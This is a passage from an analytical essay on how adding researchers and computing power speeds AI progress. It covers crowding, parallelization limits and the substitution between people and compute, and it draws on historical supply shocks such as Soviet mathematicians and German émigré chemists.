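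Including compute also narrows much of the gap between estimates that count researchers differently. If people are a third of effort and compute is the rest, r is about 1.3 when the number of researchers grows by 20% a year and 1.0 when it grows 2.5-fold a year. Without compute, r was 6.0 and 1.2 at those growth rates. The very high values came largely from crediting researchers with progress that more computing power helped to produce. Some of the gap remains, because universities probably spend a larger share of their budgets on people. If people were two-thirds of effort across the whole field, r would be about 2.1 with 20% growth.

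The head counts are also doubtful because, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, they include all staff, not just researchers. Even OpenAI's total staff grew by only about 80% a year between 2021 and early 2025, so the threefold figure is at the high end.

AI labour is the least certain input. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of the calculation because it was probably small until recently, and no company publishes its spending on it. But in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistants and agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If such tools averaged 5% of research spending while their use grew that fast, total effort would have been growing about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency still tripling, r would be about 0.7.

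An r near 1 is a reasonable central estimate for AI, and values from about 0.6 to 2 are consistent with the evidence. The published estimates are not fully independent, because Eth and Davidson use Erdil and colleagues' result for computer vision, and all of them rely on a few disputed estimates of efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their research spending by type of input, which would remove much of the guesswork about research effort.

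Under this accounting, adding researchers alone also has a limited effect. If salaries are a third of research spending, doubling the number of researchers alone raises research effort by about 26%. With λ at 0.5, the rate of progress rises by only 12%. The calculation assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computers, and the gain would be smaller if they couldn't.

### Fast and slow growth in staff

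Two fields with the same r can benefit very differently from new researchers, depending on how quickly those researchers arrive. Suppose a field's staff grows from 1,000 to 10,000, with r at 1.2 and λ at 0.5, and staff is the only input. If the growth takes ten years, at a steady 26% a year, efficiency rises to about 16 times its starting level. If it takes one year, efficiency rises to only 1.6 times its starting level by the end of that year.

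Most of that difference is because the second field has had so little time. It is fairer to compare the fields after they have used the same amount of labour. If the second field keeps its 10,000 people, it takes about four and a half years to use as many person-years as the first uses in ten. By then its efficiency has risen ninefold, compared with 16-fold for the first. With λ at 1, both would have gained 16-fold, so crowding accounts for all of the remaining gap.

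The rapid expansion still produces results sooner, since the slowly growing field has improved only about 3.5-fold after four and a half years. But the fast-growing field gets less from each person-year, which matters when salaries are high or when the new researchers give up useful work elsewhere. A laboratory whose staff grows 2.5-fold a year completes a tenfold expansion in about two and a half years, so it should be closer to the rapid case.

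During a rapid expansion, researchers lose time to training as well as to duplicated work and waiting. New employees take time to learn a laboratory's code and methods, and experienced researchers have to stop their own work to teach them.

Eth and Davidson omit crowding from their main projections, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Including it would bring their fast and slow projections closer together, because extra researchers would speed up progress less and a shortage would slow it less.

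### A ceiling on parallel work

A constant λ may understate the problem. If λ stays at 0.5, a field can progress ten times as fast with 100 times as many researchers, and 100 times as fast with 10,000 times as many. In an essay for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this relationship can't hold without limit.

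His example is doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, because many engineers could then test changes at once. Without one, most of the extra engineers would have to wait.

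Trammell therefore proposes that effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer: the researchers and equipment available, or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide their work and put the results together. In symbols,

effective effort = min(R, P)

where P is the most effort that people can use at once with current tools. Below this ceiling, the usual equation still applies, including its crowding exponent. Above it, extra researchers add nothing until better tools raise P.

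Trammell says AI research has at least two such limits. Training a model involves many calculations that depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips make each experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to share results, avoid repeating one another's work and agree on which directions to pursue, and this becomes harder as their number grows.

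Trammell focuses mainly on AI systems that could vastly increase the number of researchers. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once but not keep raising it.

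He thinks the ceiling has seldom been the main limit, because tools for working in parallel improved fast enough and researchers were scarcer. His argument is therefore less important for a field that adds 20% more researchers a year, but it could matter for a laboratory that triples its staff every year or a single project that receives hundreds of new people. If it does, an estimate of λ from a period of slow growth would overstate the progress from a sudden expansion.

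### How little is known about crowding

Trammell doesn't estimate how quickly the ceiling rises, and says that hardly anyone has studied it. The evidence on λ is only slightly better. The most precise estimate, 0.39, comes from chess, but it measures the effect of running more tests rather than adding researchers. The estimates that count authors have central values above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but their ranges are wide enough to be compatible with severe crowding too.

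An experiment could measure crowding better than historical data can. Trammell suggests giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time and measuring how much more the larger groups achieve. The fixed time is important because a group's progress can slow either from crowding, where members get in one another's way, or from running out of easy improvements.

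A related test shows how hard it is to separate the two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, let AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents may have used up the improvements they could find, so the result is weak evidence about how well many researchers work side by side.

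Results from AI agents might not apply to people, since agents can share code and notes instantly and need no training when they join a project. For human researchers, λ is probably below 1, because some duplication and waiting are hard to avoid, and Sequeira and Neves found fairly strong crowding in other fields. But plausible values of λ give very different results. If people and computers both doubled, AI progress would speed up by about 31% with the value from chess, and by 74% if λ were 0.8.

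## How far researchers depend on computing power

If a laboratory hires researchers faster than it buys chips, each researcher gets less experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. An extra researcher contributes a lot if careful thought can replace some of those tests, but very little if every idea has to wait for a free machine.

### A formula for people and computers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, describe AI research with a formula that economists often use for factories:

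output = A K^α L^(1−α)

In the formula A·K^α·L^(1−α) for research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is everything else that makes research productive, rather than algorithmic efficiency. Douglas and Verstyuk set α at 0.20. With that value, doubling the researchers alone multiplies output by 2^0.8, or 1.74, while doubling computing power alone multiplies it by 2^0.2, or 1.15. Doubling both exactly doubles output, so the formula does not account for crowding.

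They use it to explain why the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled only every ten years, while computing power has doubled roughly every two. In ten years, computing power doubles five times, growing 32-fold. The number 32 raised to the power of 0.2 is 2, which matches the growth in papers and patents.

This result holds only if the number of researchers stays the same. Under the formula, output rises about 2.5-fold in a decade if that number grows by 3% a year, and more than eightfold if it grows by 20% a year, which is roughly how fast the number of people publishing AI research has grown.

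Douglas and Verstyuk include growth in labour when they compare the formula with five decades of data. They measure labour by the number of Americans who work as computer systems analysts or computer scientists, which has grown much more slowly since 2000. With this measure, the formula fits the data on papers and patents quite well. Using a count of AI researchers instead would have required a different α.

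The formula predicts the performance of AI systems less accurately. Douglas and Verstyuk's index of machine-learning benchmarks doubles every 2.5 to 3 years, and patents have grown about as fast since 2012. Douglas and Verstyuk hold AI's share of all computing power constant, but they suspect it has risen. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, equaled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. But a sixfold rise in AI's share would add only 43% to output over those twelve years, far too little to close the gap between predicted and measured growth.

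Computing power for AI may have doubled more often than every two years. The amount used to train landmark models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. At that rate, the formula gives a doubling of output every 2.5 years, even with no growth in the number of researchers. Faster growth in researchers could explain the index almost as well. If computing power doubles every two years and the number of researchers grows by 20% a year, output doubles about every three years. Combining the faster growth in computing power with the faster growth in researchers gives a doubling every 20 months, which is too fast to match the index. The index therefore can't show whether researchers or computing power caused the faster growth in output.

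### Where the 0.20 comes from

Douglas and Verstyuk inferred α from pay rather than estimating it from research output. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they used spending shares as a guide to what each input contributes. In 2017, employees of American firms that provide scientific research and development services received about 80% of the value those firms added, and the remaining 20% went to capital. Capital's share for the US economy as a whole is about 45%.

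That industry covers far more than AI. Value added also excludes whatever a firm buys from other firms. If a laboratory rents its computers from a cloud provider, the rent isn't counted, so payroll looks like a larger share of research costs than it is. Douglas and Verstyuk consider 0.20 an upper limit, because some of the non-payroll share belongs to inputs such as energy. But for AI laboratories, which rent computers on an enormous scale, 0.20 is more likely to be too low.

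*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar simplification for research in general. Labour accounts for about 70% of US research spending, so the paper applies an exponent of 0.7 to the number of researchers. Doubling that number would then raise research effort by 62%.

Estimates from AI research itself give computing power a larger role. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, analysed 136 deep-learning models from 2012 to 2021 that classify images or locate objects in them. For each model, they compared the computing power it used with its improvement over the usual baseline of the time. They measured the people involved by scoring each team's track record with a neural network trained on about 49,000 publications.

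Across both tasks, 1% more computing power was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and a 1% higher team score with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. These results imply that an efficient company would spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on computing, depending on the task and the version of the analysis. In most American science and engineering, equipment accounts for only 3% to 20% of research spending.

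The team score has no natural unit, so doubling it does not mean doubling the staff. Besiroglu and colleagues also compare papers from the same period, which shows how much a better-equipped team achieves but not how a field benefits from more teams. Their measure of computing power covers the published model but not the failed experiments before it.

### The elasticity of substitution

A formula with fixed exponents assumes that people and computers can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure how easily one replaces the other with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which a company raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computers. Fixed exponents imply that σ is exactly 1.

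Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips and 100 researchers, each of whom needs ten chips to do anything useful. Another 100 researchers would add nothing, because there are no chips left for them. In this case σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is zero. If σ is well above 1, the newcomers can contribute by designing better experiments, catching mistakes before an expensive run, or testing ideas in smaller models.

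A more general formula covers both cases:

research effort = (cK^ρ + (1 − c)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The constant c sets how important computing power is at the start. The table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level, with c set to two-thirds and computing power held fixed.

| Number of researchers | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
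| 10 times as many | 1.05 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 100 times as many | 1.05 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16.0 |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is below 1, adding researchers without adding computing power can raise research effort only up to a limit. At a σ of 0.5, that limit is 1.5 times the starting level, while at a σ of 2 there is no limit.

For a doubling of staff, though, it hardly matters whether σ is 0.5 or 2. Most of the debate about σ concerns AI systems that could do research themselves and so multiply the supply of labour by hundreds or thousands. Human newcomers increase that supply much less, so for them σ matters mainly if it is close to zero.

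Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates of σ are all close to 1, but their method relies on an approximation that is accurate only near 1, so it would be poor at detecting a very different value.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If each company chooses the cheapest mix of people and computers for its research, σ can be inferred from how that mix changes as prices change.

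Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which means that if staff became twice as expensive relative to computing, a company would use about six times as much computing power per employee.

Whitfill and Wu get a different estimate, −0.10, when they count experiments instead of raw computing power. Researchers may have to test an idea in a model nearly as large as the best ones to know whether it works there, and those tests need more compute as models grow. If a company's research compute and its largest training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

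The estimates differ because the relevant prices moved in opposite directions. Raw computing power became cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that it could replace staff. Full-size experiments became more expensive relative to wages, but companies still spent a growing share on them, which suggests that staff could not replace experiments.

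Both estimates depend on a rough assumption about research compute, because the companies don't publish their figures. Whitfill and Wu start from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They apply that ratio to all four companies in every year.

This most weakens the estimate based on experiments, because that estimate assumes the number of full-size experiments stayed constant. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold between 2021 and early 2025, and companies would have had no reason to hire researchers who were useless without more experiments. Perhaps the companies ran more experiments than the assumption allows, or learned more from small ones. Many of the new employees may also have worked on products instead of research. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

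They also question the estimate of 2.58. If raw computing power were the right measure, they argue, σ should stay the same when they add the size of training runs to the equation, but it falls to about zero. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they calculated research compute from training compute. Any error in one is also in the other, and those shared errors could change the result even if 2.58 were correct.

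The estimate of 2.58 also varies with the data. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but a value of 0.89 would set an upper limit on what extra researchers can achieve. The estimates based on experiments vary less, from −0.77 to 0.13 across these and other checks, but all depend on the assumption of a fixed ratio.

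A value of σ near 1 is a reasonable working assumption for AI research as a whole, but σ may well be much lower for ideas that researchers can test only on very large models. Tadepalli likewise thinks experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves this out of his model.

### What laboratory researchers expect

People who run these experiments also expect computing power to limit progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews held in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies who thought 30 times as fast as a person. This would multiply the labour supply by 900, while computing power for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

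The researchers guessed that AI progress would become two to 20 times as fast. Most saw the time experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said experiments were already queued for computers.

If the rate of progress is proportional to labour raised to a fixed power, these guesses imply an exponent of 0.10 to 0.44. Doubling the number of researchers would then speed up progress by 7% to 36%. The first doubling could help more than this, because the shortage of computing power would worsen as labour increased.

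Some kinds of research depend less on computing power than others. The interviewees said that the time needed to write code usually limits small experiments. One thought that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, is limited more by talent than by computing power. New researchers could contribute a good deal to such work even without more chips.

Small experiments are less useful when their results don't carry over to large models. One interviewee gave the example of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the idea only on small models might have given up on it.

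Five people are a very small sample, and the interviewers found them through their professional contacts. Forethought considers the interviewees' views most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewees were also imagining tireless digital workers, which differ from human recruits in many ways besides number.

### What one company spends

Anthropic's 2026 prospectus for its planned stock-market listing includes some of the spending data that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that computing is the company's largest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion went to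 training, research and the company's own use of its models.

The cost of staff is harder to establish. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion in stock-based pay over the same six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That figure covers the whole company, not only researchers, but excludes restricted stock that Anthropic will expense only when its listing is complete. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the prospectus, as reported in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

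If cash pay averages $400,000 a year and half of all pay goes to research staff, Anthropic would have spent about $1.6 billion on researchers in the first half of 2026. Together with the $5.93 billion for computing, that would make researchers' pay about 22% of research spending.

However, the $5.93 billion includes the training of models that Anthropic sells. If only a quarter of it paid for experiments, as the ratio reported for OpenAI would imply, people would make up about 52%. Including the restricted stock would raise their share further.

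With σ at 1, doubling only the number of researchers would raise research effort by 16% if people account for 22% of spending, and by 43% if they account for 52%. Both are well below the 74% that Douglas and Verstyuk's exponents imply.

### How much progress newcomers could explain

When σ is 1, each input's contribution to growth in research effort is its growth rate multiplied by its share of spending. The table shows the percentage of that growth that comes from adding people. It assumes that computing power for research grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has recently done.

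| People's share of research spending | Number of people grows 20% a year | Number of people grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 16% |
| 33% | 7% | 28% |
| 50% | 13% | 43% |
| 80% (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 38% | 75% |

The lower growth rate suits the whole field, and the higher one suits the leading laboratories. The weight on people in the last row is probably too high for a laboratory. Excluding that row, newcomers account for about 4% to 13% of the growth in effort across the field, and 16% to 43% at the leading laboratories. The laboratory figures are probably too high because they are based on total staff.

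When progress is steady, the same percentages apply to the improvement in algorithmic efficiency, but they overstate newcomers' share of the total improvement in AI models because larger training runs also improve models directly. If efficiency triples each year and the computing power of training runs rises 4.5-fold, better methods account for about 42% of the combined gain. A group that contributed 28% of the progress in methods would then have contributed about 12% of the total.

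These percentages could be badly wrong if σ is close to zero, because the input that grows more slowly would then limit the growth in effort and account for nearly all of it. If researchers need raw computing power, the slower input is people, since the supply of chips grew much faster than the number of researchers. The inflow of people would then explain almost all of the growth in effort. If researchers need full-size experiments instead, the number of experiments may have been the limit, and newcomers would have added very little.

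Even with σ at 1, the table assumes that computing power would have grown just as fast without the inflow. If people account for a third of research spending and their number grows 2.5-fold a year, research effort grows threefold a year. Without the inflow, it would still grow 2.2-fold, provided that companies bought just as many chips. They would probably have bought fewer without the people to use them, so some of the growth attributed to computing power in the table may be due to the inflow.

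## What happened when researcher supply changed suddenly

Trends in AI can't show how much progress would have occurred without the newcomers, partly because progress itself draws people in. A sudden change from outside the field avoids this problem. When a state collapses or expels its scientists, researchers arrive or disappear for reasons unrelated to how promising their subject is. Economists call this a natural experiment, and they compare the part of a field that the event affected with a similar part that it barely touched, before and after.

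Suppose two branches of chemistry each produce 100 patents a year, and then refugees who specialise in the first branch arrive. If the first branch later produces 130 patents a year and the second 110, the estimated effect of their arrival is 20 patents a year, because the first branch would presumably have reached 110 without them. The estimate is accurate only if that assumption is correct.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

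Soviet mathematicians worked in near isolation from the West for decades. The authorities opened their foreign letters and required them to get permission to publish abroad. As a result, Soviet and Western mathematicians specialised in different branches. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, report that in the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics.

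After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, including 336 who settled in the United States. Those 336 equalled about 1% of the 29,392 American mathematicians already active, but between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with seven for the Americans. They came to write about 12% of American papers in the ten most "Soviet" branches of mathematics and less than 4% in the ten most "American" ones.

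Borjas and Doran compared how American mathematicians' output changed after 1992, depending on how closely their earlier papers matched the branches that Soviet mathematicians favoured. The output of an American whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly fell by 0.13 papers a year relative to that of an American whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of an average American's output.

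Hardly anyone was at the extreme, though. The average American doctoral adviser in the data had a correlation of 0.09 with the Soviet pattern, which implies a loss of only about 0.2 papers, or 3%. The underlying estimate barely changes when Borjas and Doran allow each branch of mathematics to follow its own trend.

Younger mathematicians were hurt most. Perfect overlap raised the chance that a mathematician would stop publishing in a given year by about 50%, and by much more for those with less than ten years' experience. When a university hired an émigré, its younger American mathematicians became about ten percentage points more likely to move elsewhere, while their older colleagues stayed.

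The most exposed quarter of Americans also wrote between a tenth and a fifth fewer highly cited papers. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline, but they wrote no more highly cited papers than before. They may have been unusually adaptable, so their experience doesn't prove that collaboration protected them.

The Soviet émigrés brought new knowledge with them. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet visitor about it. He learned that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

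Jobs and funding did not keep pace with the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the full-time faculty of mathematics departments that train doctoral students grew by about 2%, and at the leading departments it shrank by 3%. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help pay for Soviet mathematicians to settle in the United States, and all of them refused.

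Borjas and Doran also estimated how many papers a year Americans would have published without the influx. For 1992–1999, they extended each person's pre-1992 career path. For the longer period, they used data up to 2008 and removed the estimated effect of overlap.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the influx | 9,482 | 7,548 |
| Published by established Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
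| Published by émigrés | 371 | 433 |
| Actual total | 9,246 | 7,831 |

The actual total is 236 papers below the prediction in the shorter period and 284 above it in the longer one. Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés roughly filled the gap the Americans left.

That conclusion is better supported for 1992–1999 than for the whole period, 1992–2008. The standard errors imply a 95% range of about −610 to +140 papers a year for 1992–1999, which excludes a net gain of all 371 émigré papers. For 1992–2008 the range is about −40 to +610. The émigrés' 433 papers are well within that range, so the data for the whole period are compatible with no displacement.

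Comparisons between countries support the idea that newcomers compete with the people already there. Across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, researchers with Soviet-style interests lost more where more émigrés settled and where mathematicians published more in journals shared with the rest of the world. China received no émigrés and shows no loss. But ten countries are a small sample, and the same two factors explain much less of the variation across all 26 countries in the study.

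### German chemists in the United States

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traced all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, and 26 of those found work in the United States.

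Moser and colleagues compared 60 classes of technology in which the émigrés held American patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. They excluded the émigrés' own patents, so the comparison measures the effect on other inventors. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose from 149 to 287 a year in the average émigré class, but only from 218 to 249 in the others. After adjusting for other differences, such as the age of each technology, the gain falls to 31%.

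The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, which would make the 31% estimate too high. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, based on the patent classes in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to think about American prospects. The second estimate was a gain of 71%.

The second estimate may be higher because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned away Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked Jewish. The second estimate also reflects only the classes where émigrés continued their earlier work, and these may have gained more than the rest.

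Both estimates weaken when Moser and colleagues allow each class to continue its pre-1933 trend. Many of the yearly effects are then no longer statistically significant, although together they still differ from zero. The gain was also largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, after a world war and a large expansion of American research, so other causes could account for much of it.

The size of the gain is another reason for caution. The estimated 31% increase amounts to about 75 extra patents a year in each of 60 classes, or about 4,500 a year in total, which is more than 170 for each of the 26 émigré professors. The true total is lower because some patents belong to several classes, but the émigrés could hardly have caused such an increase alone.

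Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors were only the most visible part of a larger movement. They found 62 younger chemists who left Germany without having held a university post, 34 of whom also went to the United States. The 31% gain may therefore reflect a much wider influx. Nobody knows how large that influx was, so dividing the gain by the number of professors would greatly exaggerate what one researcher adds.

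Most of the gain came from people new to these fields. In the émigré classes, the number of American inventors who patented in a class for the first time rose from 116 to 179 a year, while in the other classes it fell from 175 to 163. About three-quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already active in émigré classes did not become more likely to patent, and if anything became slightly less likely.

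The émigrés' collaborators were especially active. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré had eight patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, and an émigré was a co-inventor on only 134 of the later ones. But the group includes only people who patented, usually after the émigrés arrived, so some of the increase results from how the group was defined.

### Why mathematics and chemistry differ

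In the two studies, established researchers did not benefit in either field, but total output rose in chemistry and stayed about the same in mathematics. The mathematicians who arrived brought plenty of new knowledge, as the chemists did, so a lack of it can't explain the difference.

A better explanation is that mathematics had almost no room for additional people. If a department has 30 posts and gives one to an émigré, a young American has to go somewhere else. That person may take a mathematics job with more teaching and less time for research, or may leave for finance. Journal space was also limited. In 1991, as the influx began, 12% of new American mathematics doctorates were unemployed.

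Chemists faced looser limits than mathematicians. A patent granted to one inventor doesn't leave fewer for others, and companies could hire more chemists whenever they expected to profit from new products. American industrial research, and later federal science funding, grew greatly between the 1930s and the 1960s. Moser and colleagues don't measure this funding, so their data can't confirm that it made the difference. They suggest that journal space and other fixed resources may explain the result for mathematics.

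The studies also count different people. Borjas and Doran's totals include the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, but leave out Americans who started later. In chemistry, new entrants produced most of the gain, so the result for mathematics might be better if the totals included new entrants.

But the data on doctoral students make a large hidden gain unlikely. Students with a Soviet adviser published about 0.2 more papers a year than other students, but only 3% of students had one. Students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style branches published less than before. Borjas and Doran's figures imply an average net loss of about 0.03 papers a year per student.

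The length of the studies may also matter. The chemistry study follows its fields for 37 years after the dismissals, while the mathematics study covers only 17 years after the influx, and universities and funders might have needed longer than that to respond. But the losses of individual mathematicians were at least as large in 2000–2008 as in the 1990s, so there is little sign that the pressure was easing.

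The mathematics result is weak evidence on crowding (λ), because the influx hardly raised the number of people in research posts. It mostly changed who held those posts, raising the average ability of researchers.

### When researchers leave

Fabian Waldinger, one of the three economists who wrote the chemistry study, also examined the universities that the Nazis' victims had to leave. According to Borjas and Doran, he found that doctoral students did worse after losing eminent advisers, but the professors who stayed published as much as before. Moser and colleagues say that departments that lost people still had a large and lasting fall in output, because the people they hired afterwards were less able.

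Waldinger's later paper, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted for decades. The same percentage loss of buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Leading scientists and the students they would have trained are harder to replace than a laboratory, which a university can rebuild in a few years.

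People do not necessarily matter four times as much as computing power in AI. A chemist in the 1940s who lost a laboratory could often borrow space or work on theory, but a language-model researcher without computers has fewer alternatives. Modern laboratories also spend a much larger share of their budgets on equipment.

AI professors have also left their universities, though nobody forced them to. Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied departures from American universities between 2004 and 2018. Students from the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the professors who left were tenured, came from top universities or specialised in deep learning.

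These professors chose to leave, so the design is weaker than Waldinger's. For example, a university in decline might lose both its professors and its most enterprising students. Gofman and Jin report additional evidence that such university-wide or city-wide causes are unlikely. They find their data most consistent with the founders having learned less about AI.

Gofman's follow-up results fit this explanation. In Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain*, an interview about the research, he says there was no measurable effect on start-ups when a university hired a replacement with similar credentials. An earlier article from the school, *AI Brain Drain*, reports that students fared worse when a professor kept a part-time university post than when the professor left completely. A part-time professor may be too busy to teach much, and the university may see no vacancy to fill.

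Start-ups are only a loose measure of research. A student who joins Google and improves its models counts as a loss in this study if they would otherwise have founded a company. The professors who moved also stayed in AI, though they published much less afterward. The study therefore provides some evidence that departures reduce the training of the next generation, but little evidence about how fast the field advanced in the meantime.

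### Talent that never reaches research

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied people who might have become researchers but did not, by following contestants from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, into adulthood. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers and 4.5% more citations later in life. Ability at 18 therefore predicts research output even among exceptional students.

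Contestants from poorer countries produced much less mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same scores. Those from the poorest countries published about a third fewer papers and received less than half as many citations. Since their scores were the same, the gap probably has more to do with opportunity than with ability. Some of those who did not become mathematicians may have done equally valuable work in medicine or engineering, which a count of mathematics papers would not show.

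This comparison shows what people with the same score produce in different circumstances. No sudden event changed the number of these people, so it doesn't show what would happen to mathematics if all of them became mathematicians. If the number of posts stayed fixed, some would displace other mathematicians, as the Soviet émigrés did. The field would then gain the difference between the newcomers' work and the work of those they displaced.

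The same reasoning applies when AI attracts top olympiad contestants. AI gains an able researcher, and mathematics or physics may lose one. Agarwal and Gaule's results suggest that such people are hard to replace, which would make both the gain to AI and the loss to the other field larger.

### The boom and bust in American physics

The growth of American physics after the Second World War is closer in scale to AI's. Universities awarded fewer than 200 physics doctorates a year before the war and more than 1,500 by around 1970. According to the historian David Kaiser, the government paid for much of this expansion because it believed the country needed a reserve of trained physicists in case of another war.

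The boom ended abruptly when defence and education budgets tightened in the late 1960s. By 1971 about a thousand physicists were competing for some fifty jobs through the American Institute of Physics placement service. The number of new doctorates then fell by more than a third within a decade. Students who had enrolled during the boom graduated into a poor job market, as in a cobweb cycle, where supply responds to demand with a delay.

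The physics boom has no good comparison group, so researchers can't use it to estimate how much faster physics advanced. Funding, equipment and the number of researchers all grew together, as they have in AI. Physicists made many important discoveries in those decades, but some resulted from new particle accelerators and wartime advances in electronics.

The effects on how physicists worked are better documented. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012), Kaiser links the rapid growth in numbers to narrower specialisation, since nobody could keep up with the whole discipline. He has also found that teachers of large quantum mechanics classes spent less time on what the theory means and more on standard calculations, which are easier to mark. Adding people to a field can therefore change which questions they ask, which a count of papers would not show.

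### Which case AI resembles

No study isolates a supply shock to AI research as a whole. Gofman and Jin study departures from particular universities, and Miserocchi and colleagues study moves between employers, which don't change the total number of researchers. A shock to the whole field would be hard to study because AI researchers everywhere use one another's published methods. A country that received no newcomers would still benefit from what the newcomers invented elsewhere, so it would make a poor comparison group.

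AI research as a whole looks more like chemistry than mathematics. Posts, budgets and space for papers at conferences such as NeurIPS have grown with the number of researchers. Companies have also made room for young researchers, the group that lost the most in mathematics. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the median age of AI researchers in American industry fell from 39 to 37 between the early 2000s and about 2020, while in universities it stayed at 42.

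Universities may be closer to the mathematics case. Computer-science departments have recently admitted fewer doctoral students even as applications rose sharply, and they can't match the computing budgets of the largest companies. An additional academic AI researcher is therefore more likely to take a place from someone else.

In a well-funded laboratory, computing power is the scarce resource, and new researchers could displace others by using it. If experiments are already waiting for free machines, a new researcher's experiment delays someone else's, just as hiring an émigré mathematician in the 1990s filled a post that another mathematician could have held. But the supply of chips has grown far faster than mathematics faculties did then, so the shortage slows newcomers down without keeping them out.

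How much new researchers add would depend on whether computing power grows with them. With salaries at a third of research spending, doubling the staff alone raises research effort by about 26%, while doubling both staff and computing power raises it by 100%.

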